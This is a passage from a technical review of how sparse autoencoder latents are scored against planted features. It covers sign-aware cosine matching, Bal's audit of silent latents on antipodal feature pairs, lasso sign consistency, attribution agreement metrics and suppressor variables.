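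The test gives good evidence that a signed latent can be well calibrated in both directions, but the data suit that design because every planted feature is a signed axis and the signed SAE has exactly one latent for each. The comparison with the plain SAE is also rough, because the same penalty strength made the plain SAE noticeably sparser than the gated SAEs. The match between the signed gated SAE and the double-width gated SAE is better supported, since it held over a broad range of L0 when the researchers varied the penalty.

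### Squared error and R²

Squared error, E[(ĉ − c)²], counts every kind of mistake in a coefficient: misses, false firings, wrong signs and wrong sizes. It is in the squared units of the coefficient, so a researcher can compare it with a known noise level, as in Protocol A. But it also depends on how common and how large a feature is, so a latent that never fires has a small squared error if its feature is rare.

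R² corrects for this by dividing by the variance of the true coefficients:

R² = 1 − E[(ĉ − c)²] / s_c²

It is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for always guessing the mean, and negative for anything worse. It is also directly related to correlation:

R² = r² − (s_ĉ/s_c − r)² − (mean of ĉ − mean of c)² / s_c²

The second term penalizes estimates that vary too much or too little, and the third penalizes estimates that are too high or too low on average. Correlation leaves out both penalties. In the example with estimates of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, r² is 1 but R² is 0.625, and the whole difference comes from the third term.

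Over all 1,200 samples in the earlier table, R² is −0.79 for the latent with 120 false firings, 0.48 for the one that misses half its samples, 0.85 for the one with a constant value, and 0.94 for the one whose values are 0.5 too low. R² therefore reflects the false firings that the slope and the active-sample correlation left out. But the latent with a constant value still scores high, because most of the variance over all samples comes from whether the feature is present. Over active samples only, its R² is 0. A low R² also doesn't show what went wrong, so correlation and slope remain useful for telling whether the estimates are scattered or merely on the wrong scale.

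Papers also use R² for other quantities. Joshi and colleagues fit a regression that predicts each planted feature from all the latents together, then compute R² on new samples. This R² stays near zero for random values, but it can reach 1 even if every latent is a mixture of features. Choi and colleagues use R² for the share of variance that an SAE explains in its input. That share can be moderate even when the coefficients are almost entirely wrong. In their test with 9,216 planted features, a TopK SAE had an input R² of 0.40 and an average coefficient correlation of 0.05.

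## Can a latent match a planted direction and still have the wrong sign?

A latent that cannot be negative can only add its decoder direction to the reconstruction, so a latent along u cannot represent a feature along −u. Most matching scores still count the two as a perfect match because they use the absolute value of the cosine.

### Why most scores ignore the sign

The absolute value makes sense when the planted coefficients can be positive or negative. Song and colleagues drew coefficients from a normal distribution, so each feature's coefficient is negative as often as positive. Flipping the signs of a planted direction and all its coefficients leaves such data unchanged, so no method could tell which of the two directions the experimenter planted. Likewise, the uniqueness theorem behind their argument determines each direction only up to a scaling factor, which may be negative.

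That argument holds only if the latent's value can change sign along with its direction. If it can't, one direction covers only half of the feature's occurrences. An SAE with a single non-negative latent for each of Song and colleagues' planted directions could have an MCC of 1, yet each latent would stay at zero whenever its coefficient had the wrong sign.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also match by absolute cosine, although their planted coefficients are never negative, so each direction has a correct sign. This probably does little harm in their benchmark, because random directions in 768 dimensions are almost never close to opposite, and the separate firing score would reveal a latent that pointed the wrong way. This check works best if both scores use the same latent-feature pairs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses one-to-one pairs for its direction score but each latent's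 best-correlated feature for its firing score, so a latent could get the two scores from different features.

Toy networks are more exposed to the problem, because their training sets the directions and often makes two features antipodal.

### Three ways to test a match

In an audit published in July 2026, Bal tested whether latents with a high cosine to a planted feature respond to that feature. The planted features came from the toy network that passes 32 features through 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's hidden vectors and audited two of them. The good SAE keeps 4 latents active per sample, and the poor one keeps 13 even though a sample contains only 1.6 features on average. Bal matched each feature to the latent with the highest absolute cosine, let features share a latent, and counted a feature as recovered if that value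 was at least 0.90.

The audit first measures the fired fraction, which is how often a feature's matched latent is active on samples containing that feature. Bal used 500 samples containing only that feature. If the latent fires on none of them, its true firing rate on such samples is very likely below 0.6%. Presenting the feature alone prevents other features from activating the latent. But a feature appears alone in only about a fifth of its occurrences in the training data, so the test leaves out most of the situations in which features interact.

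The second measurement is ablation, which means setting a latent to zero and seeing what changes. Bal encodes a sample containing only the target feature, sets the matched latent to zero, decodes the result and passes it through the toy network's output stage. The score is

ablation specificity = (drop in the target feature's output) / (average absolute change in the other outputs)

If the target's output drops by 0.40 and the others change by 0.002 on average, the specificity is 200. Specificity can be high even when there is a large side effect, because the denominator averages over 31 outputs. If one of them changed as much as the target and the other 30 stayed the same, the specificity would still be 31. The output stage also ends in a ReLU, which keeps most of the other outputs at zero when only one feature is present, so small changes in their pre-ReLU values aren't measured.

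If the latent was already zero, ablating it changes nothing and the ratio is 0/0. Bal records this as a specificity of 0, the same score an active latent gets when ablating it has no effect on the target. The fired fraction distinguishes the two cases.

Steering is the third measurement. Bal takes samples without the target feature, sets the matched latent to a fixed value, and compares the rise in the target's output with the changes in the other features' outputs. The fixed value must have the right sign. Bal's first version always pushed the latent towards +1. In a test case where the latent pointed away from its feature, this moved the feature's output into the range that the ReLU sets to zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0. Bal then changed the matching code to return the sign separately from the absolute cosine, and made the sign a required input for steering.

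### The audit's results

Bal ran the audit twice. The second run controlled every source of randomness in the software, so that anyone using the same setup would get identical results. It also retrained both SAEs, which changed the counts:

| | Good SAE (k = 4) | Poor SAE (k = 13) |
|---|---|---|
| First run: matched latent never fires | 2 of 22 pairs | 17 of 22 pairs |
| Rerun: features recovered at 0.90 | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
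| Rerun: recovered, but latent never fires | 2 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
| Rerun: absolute cosines of those matches | 0.9997, 0.9998 | 0.986, 0.994, 0.9995 |
| Rerun: median ablation specificity | 134 | 68 |
| Rerun: median steering specificity | 38 | 17 |

(The two medians also include a few recovered features that the toy network represents poorly.)

All five matches that failed in the rerun had cosines of at least 0.986, so a stricter threshold of 0.95 would not have excluded any of them.

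The audit's best-known figure, 77%, is the share of all matched pairs that had a silent latent (17 of 22) in the poor SAE from the first run. The abstract wrongly gives it as the maximum share among features that pass the 0.90 bar. Most of the 17 silent pairs must have been below the bar, because Bal's results table gives k = 13 SAEs an average recovery rate of 11%, or two to three features out of 22. The only silent pair that Bal identifies as above the bar is feature 20, at 0.92. For features that did pass, the rerun's 3 in 18, or 17%, is the appropriate figure. The abstract's 9% for the good SAE is correct, because all 22 of its features passed.

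A latent's failure to activate is much less informative when its cosine with the planted direction is below the matching threshold. With 128 latents in 8 dimensions, even random directions have an average best cosine of about 0.83, so a poor match may have nothing to do with the feature. About half of such chance matches would also point the wrong way, which alone would usually keep those latents from activating.

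In the rerun, the poor SAE recovered 18 of 22 features (82%), while the k = 13 SAEs in the first run averaged 11%, with a spread of six percentage points across three seeds. Bal attributes the changed counts to the different weights that the controlled software produced. Such a large jump is hard to explain by ordinary variation in training, so it is best to treat the two poor SAEs as different models.

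The difference between the two rates in the rerun could easily be due to chance. If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 1% to 29% for 2 in 22 and about 4% to 41% for 3 in 18.

### Features 1 and 8

In the toy network, features 1 and 8 are almost exactly opposite, with a cosine of −0.9998. In the good SAE, both have latent 78 as their closest match. Features 0 and 5 are in the same position with latent 22:

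| Latent | Feature | Direction | Fired fraction | Ablation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 1 | Same | 100% | 535 |
| 78 | 8 | Opposite | 0% | 0 |
| 22 | 0 | Same | 100% | 347 |
| 22 | 5 | Opposite | 0% | 0 |

Let u be the decoder direction of latent 78. If we ignore the tiny misalignments, feature 1 adds a positive multiple of u and feature 8 adds a negative one. The latent fires only for feature 1, so ablating it removes feature 1 from the reconstruction and changes nothing for feature 8.

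If the latent is forced to −0.6 on a sample that contains neither feature, the decoder adds −0.6u. This is the vector that feature 8 adds when its size is 0.6, and the network's output for feature 8 rises. Bal measured a steering specificity of 310 for feature 8 and 203 for feature 5. The three silent matches in the poor SAE scored between 143 and 261. All five scores are far above the medians for steering, although ablating the same latents had no effect.

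Bal therefore distinguishes a latent that fails to read a feature from one that can't be used to write it. A monitoring system built on latent 78 would never detect feature 8, but an engineer could still use the latent's direction to produce it.

The steering result is weaker evidence about the SAE than its size suggests. Latent 78 never takes a negative value by itself, so forcing it to −0.6 bypasses the encoder. Its decoder direction is within about 1.4 degrees of pointing exactly opposite to feature 8, so steering with a negative value is almost the same as adding the planted feature by hand. The result therefore mostly confirms the cosine.

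### Does feature 8 have a latent of its own?

Bal attributes the problem to the SAE learning one latent for the whole axis, and says better training can't solve it because it would only align that latent more exactly. Other evidence suggests that the matching rule, which picks the latent with the highest absolute cosine, may be responsible. If one latent has a cosine of −0.9997 with feature 8 and another has +0.9990, the rule picks the first, even though it never fires for feature 8 and the second might fire every time.

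Features 2 and 4 give a reason to suspect this. They are also antipodal, and in the poor SAE they share a latent that fires for only one of them. In the good SAE, both have matched latents that fire, so an antipodal pair does not always leave one feature without a working match. A single non-negative latent is unlikely to fire for both of two opposite features when each is presented alone, so the good SAE almost certainly has a separate latent for each direction.

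Reconstruction error also suggests that, in the poor SAE, other latents represent the three features whose matches are silent. In the first run, k = 13 SAEs had an average squared error of 0.0003. If feature sizes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the networks of Elhage and colleagues, omitting three features entirely would add at least 0.006. The retrained SAE could therefore be missing all three only if it reconstructs its input far less accurately than the first-run SAEs did. The good SAE's error is higher, at about 0.011, so it could be missing two features.

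Theory also favors two latents. William Dorrell shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that, for one-dimensional data with an L1 penalty and an ideal encoder, a single latent is enough only if more than half of the samples lie at one end of the data's range. On the axis that features 1 and 8 share, about 90% of samples are at zero, which is in the middle of the range, so the best solution should have one latent on each side of zero. This may not hold for a TopK SAE in eight dimensions.

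Bal's figures therefore measure how often the latent chosen by absolute cosine is silent, which may be higher than the share of features that no latent detects. Repeating the match with signed cosine would distinguish the two rates. Whatever the result, latent 78 should not count as a match for feature 8, as it does under absolute cosine. An SAE whose latents can take both signs, as in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, could cover both features with one latent.

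SAEs for language models also contain pairs of opposite latents. Dorrell cites a study of Google's Gemma 2 models in which latents active on 10–50% of the data formed such pairs. A researcher who matched a known direction to one of these pairs by absolute cosine would get nearly equal scores for both latents, and might pick the one that is inactive when the feature is present. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) looks for these pairs using an antipodality score, which is close to 1 only if both the encoder weights and the decoder directions of two latents are nearly opposite.

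### Latents that miss the TopK cut

A latent can also stay at zero when its decoder direction has the right sign. A TopK SAE ranks latents by their encoder values, and the encoder weights are separate from the decoder directions. Suppose the SAE keeps the two largest values, and a feature produces values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in three latents. The third latent is set to zero, even if its decoder direction is the closest to the feature.

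Bal calls this competitive inertness and regards it as the main cause of the 17 silent pairs in the first run. The evidence for this is weak because most of those pairs fell below the recovery bar and may not have been real matches. In the rerun, antipodal pairs account for all five silent matches on Linux, the reference system.

On Windows, the same version of the software gave 19 recovered features for the poor SAE instead of 18, and four silent matches instead of three. The extra match was a feature with a cosine of 0.924 and no antipodal partner. Bal traces the change to the two builds rounding the last digit differently, as this feature was close to both the 0.90 threshold and the TopK cutoff. Counts for the good SAE did not change.

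The two causes need different checks. A researcher can find a match with the wrong sign from the decoder directions alone, by looking for a latent that matches two features with opposite signs. The researcher has to run the encoder on samples containing the feature to find a latent that falls below the threshold, or to detect feature absorption, in which a more specific latent takes over some of a feature's occurrences.

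### Directions and activation patterns

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* (ICML 2026) generalizes this result by showing that recovering a planted feature's direction does not imply recovering its activation pattern (the samples on which it is present), or the reverse. Suvorikova and colleagues proved a similar independence for pairs of latents, but the ICML paper concerns planted features and also analyzes the training objective. It finds that several failures of recovery can lower the objective even with unlimited data, so more data or a better optimizer need not remove them.

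Latent 78 lies along feature 8's axis but does not share its activation pattern. The child's latent in the earlier absorption example has the opposite problem. It fires on exactly the right samples, but its cosine with the child's direction is only 0.71.

The paper gives conditions under which direction and activation pattern do coincide. One is that a single feature dominates the samples on which a latent fires. The best decoder direction depends on what those samples have in common, so if they share one feature and everything else averages out, the direction will be close to that feature's. Another condition is that the learned directions form a regular simplex, where every pair of directions is separated by the same angle, like lines from the center of an equilateral triangle to its corners.

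The encoder also limits which firing patterns a latent can have. A standard latent applies one ReLU to a weighted sum, so it fires only on one side of a flat boundary. No choice of weights will make it fire at both ends of an axis and stay silent in between, even if that is the right pattern.

An SAE may also represent a feature that no single latent matches perfectly. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026), which studies how features in one layer give rise to features in the next, points out that two features can together produce a third even if each has a low cosine with it. Several latents could similarly reconstruct feature 8 together, even if none of them points along it.

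### How well does the cosine predict the rest?

Decoder cosine is still a useful guide in ordinary cases. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared latents from two GPT-2 SAEs, with 768 and 1,536 latents. For pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine explained 87% of the variation in activation similarity. The 0.5 cutoff excludes pairs that point in opposite directions, where an absolute cosine would be most misleading.

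Bal's results suggest that the cosine is less informative in a worse SAE. Among matches that fired, the cosine's correlation with log ablation specificity was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the poor one. With only 21 and 18 pairs, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.68 to 0.94 and 0 to 0.77, so the correlation in the poor SAE could be anywhere from absent to strong.

Bal also applied the audit to the published SAE for GPT-2 small. This test had no planted directions, so Bal estimated a direction for each of the 83 concepts by subtracting the average activation on eight prompts without the concept from the average on eight prompts with it. The recovery bar was lower, at 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and one of them had a latent that never fired. But eight prompts are too few to establish that a latent is silent, since a latent that fires on 30% of a concept's occurrences would miss all eight about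 6% of the time. The median ablation specificity was 1.6, compared with 134 for the good toy SAE, so removing a matched latent affected its own concept only slightly more than the others.

A single author carried out the toy audit, and it has not been repeated on a range of networks. The rerun trained each SAE once, so it doesn't measure how much the number of silent matches varies between seeds. The five silent matches come from only three antipodal pairs, because both SAEs were trained on the same toy network and two of the pairs appear in both. One example is enough to prove that some near-perfect matches never fire, so that finding is well supported. The rates of 9% and 17% describe these two SAEs and aren't a reliable guide to the rate in others.

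### A cheap order of checks

The three kinds of check differ greatly in cost, so a researcher can use the cheaper ones to decide where to spend effort on the others:

1. Compute the signed cosine between every planted feature and every latent. This needs only the decoder directions. If latents cannot be negative, match each feature to the latent with the highest signed cosine, and list any latent that has a strongly negative cosine with a second feature. For feature 8, this would reject latent 78 immediately and show whether another latent lies on the correct side.
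2. Measure the fired fraction, which takes one pass through the encoder. Samples that contain the feature alone give the clearest answer about that latent, and ordinary samples show whether it still fires when other features are present. Report the fraction itself alongside precision, because a latent that fires on 1% of samples is not silent but is still useless as a detector.
3. Intervene on the matches that remain, using the correct sign. Ablation tests whether the latent's activity contributes to the feature's output, and steering tests whether adding its direction produces the feature.

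How to evaluate a latent depends on its intended use. Shi and colleagues distinguish monitoring, which requires a variable to be readable from the activations, from intervention, which depends on what happens when someone changes it. They warn that changing a latent that detects a concept well can still alter other behavior. Firing recall and precision on realistic samples matter more for monitoring than a large steering effect does. A latent that never fires may still supply a useful direction for steering, as latent 78 does for feature 8.

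Even a perfect cosine similarity doesn't determine the effect of an intervention, because later layers can change the angles between directions. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore define a separate causal similarity, which compares how two latents change the model's output. Two latents can point in different directions and still have similar effects if the rest of the network responds mainly to the part they share.

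## How are signs scored when the planted truth is a set of regression coefficients?

In regression, the planted truth is a list of numbers that give the strength and direction of each input's effect on an outcome. The experimenter chooses the numbers, generates data from them, and tests whether a method can work out which inputs matter and whether each one raises or lowers the outcome. Statisticians ran such tests long before SAEs existed. The usual model is

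y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_p x_p + ε

where y is the outcome, the x's are the inputs (or predictors), the β's are the regression coefficients and ε is noise. In logistic regression, the same weighted sum sets the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. A regression coefficient is the same for every sample, unlike the true coefficients of earlier sections. Many of the β's are usually zero, so the right answer for each input is positive, negative or zero.

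### Sign consistency

The lasso is linear regression with an L1 penalty. It minimizes the squared error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, call the method sign consistent if, as the number of samples grows, the probability approaches 1 that every estimated coefficient has the correct sign, with zero counted as a sign. This standard is strict because a tiny nonzero estimate for one irrelevant predictor makes the whole result count as wrong.

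Zhao and Yu prove that sign consistency depends almost entirely on what they call the irrepresentable condition. To check it for an irrelevant predictor, regress that predictor on the relevant ones, multiply each resulting weight by the sign of the relevant predictor's true coefficient, and add up the results. The total must lie between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant predictor. In matrix form,

|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₍₁₎)| < 1

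where C₁₁ holds the correlations among the relevant predictors, C₂₁ holds those between the irrelevant and the relevant ones, and β₍₁₎ is the list of nonzero coefficients. The sizes of the coefficients don't appear in the condition, but their signs do.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are relevant and uncorrelated, and an irrelevant predictor x₃ has a correlation of r with each. Regressing x₃ on the other two gives each a weight of r. If β₁ and β₂ have the same sign, the total is 2r or −2r, so the condition holds only when r is below 0.5. If they have opposite signs, the two terms cancel and the condition always holds.

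Zhao and Yu simulated this case with r = 2/3 and 1,000 samples. When the true coefficients were 2 and 3, the lasso selected x₃ before either relevant predictor and never dropped it. When they were −2 and 3, the lasso gave x₃ a coefficient of zero at a suitable penalty.

The lasso penalty explains the difference. In the simulation, x₃ is ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e, where e is unrelated noise. With coefficients of 2 and 3, giving x₃ a small coefficient t lets the lasso reduce the other two by ⅔t each, so the penalized sum of absolute values falls by ⅓t. The noise in x₃ adds t²/9 to the mean squared error, which is less than the reduction in the penalty when t is small. With coefficients of −2 and 3, using x₃ would shrink one coefficient but enlarge the other by the same amount, so the penalty would rise.

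With unlimited data and a penalty of λ = 0.1 on top of the mean squared error, the estimates in the first case would be 1.85, 2.85 and 0.15. Both relevant predictors have the right sign and nearly the right size, but the estimate still fails because the third coefficient should be zero. Reducing λ shrinks that coefficient without ever making it exactly zero. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) shows more generally that the lasso's estimates can converge to the true coefficients even when the irrepresentable condition fails. Treating any estimate below, say, 0.5 as zero would fix the problem here, so a sign score needs a stated rule for which estimates count as zero.

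### How often the condition holds

The condition is easy to meet when there are few relevant predictors and hard when there are many. Zhao and Yu drew random correlation matrices and counted how many satisfied it when all the nonzero coefficients were positive:

| Predictors | One eighth relevant | Half relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 34% |
| 32 | 83% | 1% |
| 128 | 43% | 0% |
| 256 | 20% | 0% |

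Another simulation used 32 predictors, five of them relevant, and 100 random designs, of which only 33 met the condition. The lasso found a fully correct set of signs at some penalty in nearly every run when the largest total was below 0.8, and almost never when it was above 1.3. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) uses the condition to explain why the lasso tends to select many irrelevant variables in high-dimensional problems.

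The same condition applies to SAEs with an L1 penalty. If the decoder directions are correct, choosing the latents for one sample is a lasso problem in which the planted directions are the predictors and the activation vector is the outcome. In the data of Korznikov and colleagues (3,200 features in 100 dimensions), a rough calculation suggests that about 70 absent features would break the condition in a typical sample, even if latents can't be negative. In that case, even an L1 SAE with a perfect decoder and an ideal encoder couldn't activate exactly the right latents at any penalty strength.

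### Agreement scores for attributions

Feature attribution methods give each input a signed score for its contribution to one prediction. They can explain models that have no coefficients to read, such as neural networks, but researchers often test them on models with coefficients. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) compared the scores from six methods with the coefficients of trained logistic regression models.

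Their scores come from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, who interviewed 25 data scientists about when two explanations disagree. Nineteen mentioned a mismatch in the signs of the top inputs. Twenty-four thought the raw values from different methods were not comparable, so the scores use only ranks and signs. Each explanation ranks the inputs by absolute value, and the first three scores below consider the top k:

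- Feature agreement is the share of the top k inputs that the two lists have in common.
- Sign agreement is the share that are in both lists with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement is the share that are in both lists with the same sign and the same rank.
- Rank correlation is Spearman's correlation between the two rankings of all the inputs.

Suppose the true coefficients are 4, −3, 2 and 1, and k is 2. Three attributions would score as follows:

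| Attribution | Feature agreement | Sign agreement | Signed rank agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4, 3, −2, −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, −4, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4, 1, 2, −3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The first attribution has every sign wrong but perfect feature agreement and rank correlation, because both metrics ignore signs. The second has every sign right, but its signed rank agreement is zero because it swaps the top two inputs. The third has the best signed rank agreement, although two of its four signs or ranks are badly wrong.

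Rank scores are unstable when planted coefficients are nearly equal. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) planted ten coefficients evenly spaced between a minimum and 1, trained a random forest on the data, and ran the attribution method LIME 50 times on each of 50 samples. The rankings became less stable as the minimum rose from 0.4 to 0.8. At 0.8, neighboring coefficients differ by about 0.02, so ranking them in the wrong order is a trivial error.

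Sign agreement also mixes two kinds of error. It divides by k, so an input missing from the top k lowers the score just as a reversed sign does. Dividing sign agreement by feature agreement gives the share of the shared inputs that have the right sign. This changes how the results of Agarwal and colleagues look. These are their scores on synthetic data with 20 inputs:

| Method | Feature agreement | Sign agreement | Signed rank agreement | Rank correlation |
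|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Gradient × input | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| SHAP | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| Random | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

SHAP's low sign agreement of 0.54 equals its feature agreement, so SHAP had the right sign for essentially every input that it shared with the true top k. Random attributions had the right sign for half of the inputs they shared with it.

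The random row also casts doubt on how the scores were averaged. The paper's appendix describes an average over all possible values of k. Two random top-k lists from 20 inputs share k/20 of their entries on average, so random attributions should get about 0.53 for feature agreement. The published 0.16 fits an average over k from 1 to 5, which is up to a quarter of the inputs. Random scores on most of the other datasets also fit an average up to a quarter of the inputs.

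### Weights and contributions

The perfect scores in the table result from using the coefficients as the answer key. For a linear model with weights w, the gradient for input j is wⱼ, up to a factor that all inputs share, so it has to match the coefficients. Gradient × input gives wⱼxⱼ, the input's contribution to this prediction. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the inputs, which for a linear model gives wⱼ(xⱼ − bⱼ), where bⱼ is the input's baseline value. Gradient × input and SHAP can therefore score lower against the weights even when the contributions they give are correct.

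Even a software setting can determine the result. Agarwal and colleagues switched off the last step of integrated gradients, which multiplies the averaged gradient by the input minus the baseline. With that step on and a baseline of zero, the method would have scored the same as gradient × input.

The sign of a contribution can also differ from the sign of the weight. Suppose a credit model has a weight of −2 on debt, and an applicant has a debt of 0.3 when the average is 0.5. Relative to the average applicant, debt contributes −2 × (0.3 − 0.5) = +0.4. A sign score based on weights would mark this positive value wrong, even though low debt helped the applicant. The problem hardly arises in *OpenXAI* because the inputs were scaled to between 0 and 1, and SHAP's results there are consistent with a baseline of zero.

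*AGOP-IxG* (2026) scores methods against contributions. Its linear test has 20 inputs, five of which have weights with random signs. The true attribution for each of those five is proportional to |wⱼ(xⱼ − mean of xⱼ)|. The absolute value discards the signs, so a method that reversed every sign could still get a perfect score.

Attributions also have to be scored against what the trained model uses, which can differ from the coefficients that generated the data. Suppose the outcome depends on inputs A and B, but C and D are strongly correlated with them. A trained model could predict well from C and D, and an attribution method that correctly reported this would score badly against the data's coefficients. Agarwal and colleagues avoid most of this problem by making the inputs in their synthetic data independent and scoring against the trained model's own coefficients. *XAI-Units* (2025) goes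 further and builds the models by hand, on the grounds that synthetic data alone can't guarantee what a trained model uses.

### Suppressor variables

Even with the right model, an input can have a large weight but no association with the outcome. Suppose one microphone records a voice z plus background noise η, so x₁ = z + η, and a second records only the noise, so x₂ = η. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the voice exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. But x₂ by itself contains no information about z. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

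Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what common attribution methods do with suppressors. In their model, z is −1 or 1, the noise in x₁ has a standard deviation of s₁, and x₂ is pure noise with a standard deviation of s₂. The two noises have a correlation of c. The ratio of the best weights is

w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂

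For one of their settings (c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5), the ratio is −1.01, so the suppressor gets slightly more weight than the input that carries the signal. Using the suppressor reduces the best possible error rate from about 13% to 3%. Reversing the noise correlation would reverse the sign of w₂, even though x₂ would still be unrelated to the outcome.

Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and permutation importance (the loss of accuracy when an input's values are shuffled) all give the suppressor a nonzero score. The few methods that give it zero all use the correlations in the data as well as the model. One is the activation pattern, which replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the microphone example, the output is z, so the pattern is positive for x₁ and zero for x₂.

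Wilming and colleagues define an input as important only if it is associated with the outcome, so they count any credit to a suppressor as an error. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that someone who acts on such credit may change an input that has no effect on the real outcome. But the model depends on x₂, so a score of zero would mislead an engineer who needs to know what happens if the second microphone breaks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that different purposes call for different evaluation criteria.

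The two criteria can even require opposite signs. If the second microphone picks up a little of the voice, so that x₂ = 0.2z + η, then z = 1.25x₁ − 1.25x₂. The correct signs are:

| Question | x₁ | x₂, noise only | x₂, with some voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which way does the prediction move if only this input rises? | + | − | − |
| Which way is this input associated with the outcome? | + | 0 | + |

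The same applies to an SAE's encoder weights. They may need to subtract features that overlap with the one they detect, so a difference from the planted direction isn't necessarily an error.

### Tests on images

*XAI-TRIS* (2023) extended these tests to images and nonlinear models. Each image contains a small Tetris-like shape on a noisy background. The shape determines the correct class, so its pixels are the answer key. The benchmark has one linear and three nonlinear tasks, each with three kinds of background. The researchers applied 16 attribution methods to three types of model.

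Popular methods often failed to do significantly better than random maps or edge detectors, which don't use the model. In some settings, a standard edge detector called a Laplace filter beat nearly all of the popular methods. One of the backgrounds is smoothed noise, so pixels near the shape share some of the shape's noise. A model can use these pixels, called suppressors, to cancel that noise.

These results are good evidence that a plausible-looking map may reveal little about the model. They are weaker evidence that the methods misdescribe the model. A classifier might need only the few pixels where two shapes differ, and a map that correctly marked those pixels would miss most of the answer key. The scores also use absolute values, so they don't test signs.

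*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same benchmark, along with brain scans containing artificial lesions, to test ways of attributing less importance to suppressors. Its attribution maps run from −1 to 1, but the ground truth still marks only which pixels matter, not the sign of their effect.

### Attributions to SAE latents

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) separates the signs in a test of attributions to SAE latents. It compares the attributions with the measured effect of steering each latent, since a real model has no planted coefficients. For a linear classifier, SHAP, integrated gradients and a third gradient-based method gave identical attributions, as the algebra requires. For a small neural network, the correlations between their rankings of 116 latents by absolute score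 ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

For the neural network, SHAP's ranking matched the measured importance much more closely among latents with strong positive SHAP values than among those with strong negative ones. The correlation was 0.77 for the 20 most positive latents, 0.20 for the 20 most negative, and 0.21 for all 116. With 20 latents in each group, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.5 to 0.9 and −0.3 to 0.6, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a single score for all the latents would have hidden the strong result for the positive ones.

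## When does one latent represent a pair of opposite features?

A latent whose value can be negative can represent both features of an antipodal pair, with positive values standing for one and negative values for the other. A latent that can't go below zero, like those in Bal's audit, can represent only one of the two, so an SAE with such latents needs two for each pair.

### One latent or two

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that non-negative latents split concepts with natural opposites, such as positive and negative sentiment. Their SAE keeps the k latent values largest in absolute size, with their signs. If two latents have encoder values of 0.4 and −0.9 and k is 1, an ordinary TopK SAE keeps the 0.4, whereas theirs keeps the −0.9.

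One non-negative latent can cover a whole axis if the SAE's offset b is shifted to one end. If coefficients run from −3 to 3 and b includes −3u, latent values from 0 to 6 reach all of them. But the latent then has to take the value 3 on every sample where both features are absent, which increases the sparsity penalty. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* gives a general rule for when the penalty is small. The best offset is the point with the smallest total distance to the data, and the SAE needs one latent for each ray from that point that contains data. For a signed axis whose coefficient is usually zero, the best offset is zero and the data lie on two rays, so the SAE needs two latents.

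The pairs of opposite latents that *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found in language models fit this account, because the pairs disappear when latents can take negative values.

A signed SAE needs fewer latents when more features have an opposite. If a share p of N features belongs to antipodal pairs, it needs N(1 − p/2) latents instead of N. With 10,000 features and p = 20%, that is 9,000. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* calculates that its signed latents, despite having three extra parameters each, reduce the total parameter count in a 2,048-dimensional model once p exceeds about 0.3%.

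This calculation assumes that the SAE pairs the right features, which the training objective doesn't guarantee. If only one feature of a pair is present at a time, an SAE with spare latents can represent the pair with one signed latent or two one-sided ones, with the same reconstruction error and number of active latents either way. The single signed latent has an advantage only when the SAE is short of latents.

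### The pair consolidation rate

Wieciech and colleagues introduced the pair consolidation rate to measure how often one latent does take over a pair. Let u be the pair's axis and c the signed true coefficient, which is positive when one feature is present and negative when the other is. A latent consolidates the pair if it meets three conditions:

- Its decoder direction has an absolute cosine with u above a threshold, such as 0.9.
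- Its value is positively correlated with c, after a change of sign if the decoder direction points towards −u.
- Its value, with the same change of sign, agrees in sign with c both when c is positive and when c is negative.

The rate is the share of pairs for which at least one latent meets all three.

The third condition rules out latents that respond to only one feature of the pair, which can still be strongly correlated with c. Non-negative latents always fail it, so an ordinary SAE has a rate of zero even if it recovers both features perfectly with two latents. The rate therefore measures how often an SAE uses a single latent for both features, and a low rate doesn't show that it has missed any.

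The definition also leaves out how often the signs must agree. A latent that has the right sign on 95% of samples would pass under a majority rule but fail under a rule that allows no errors.

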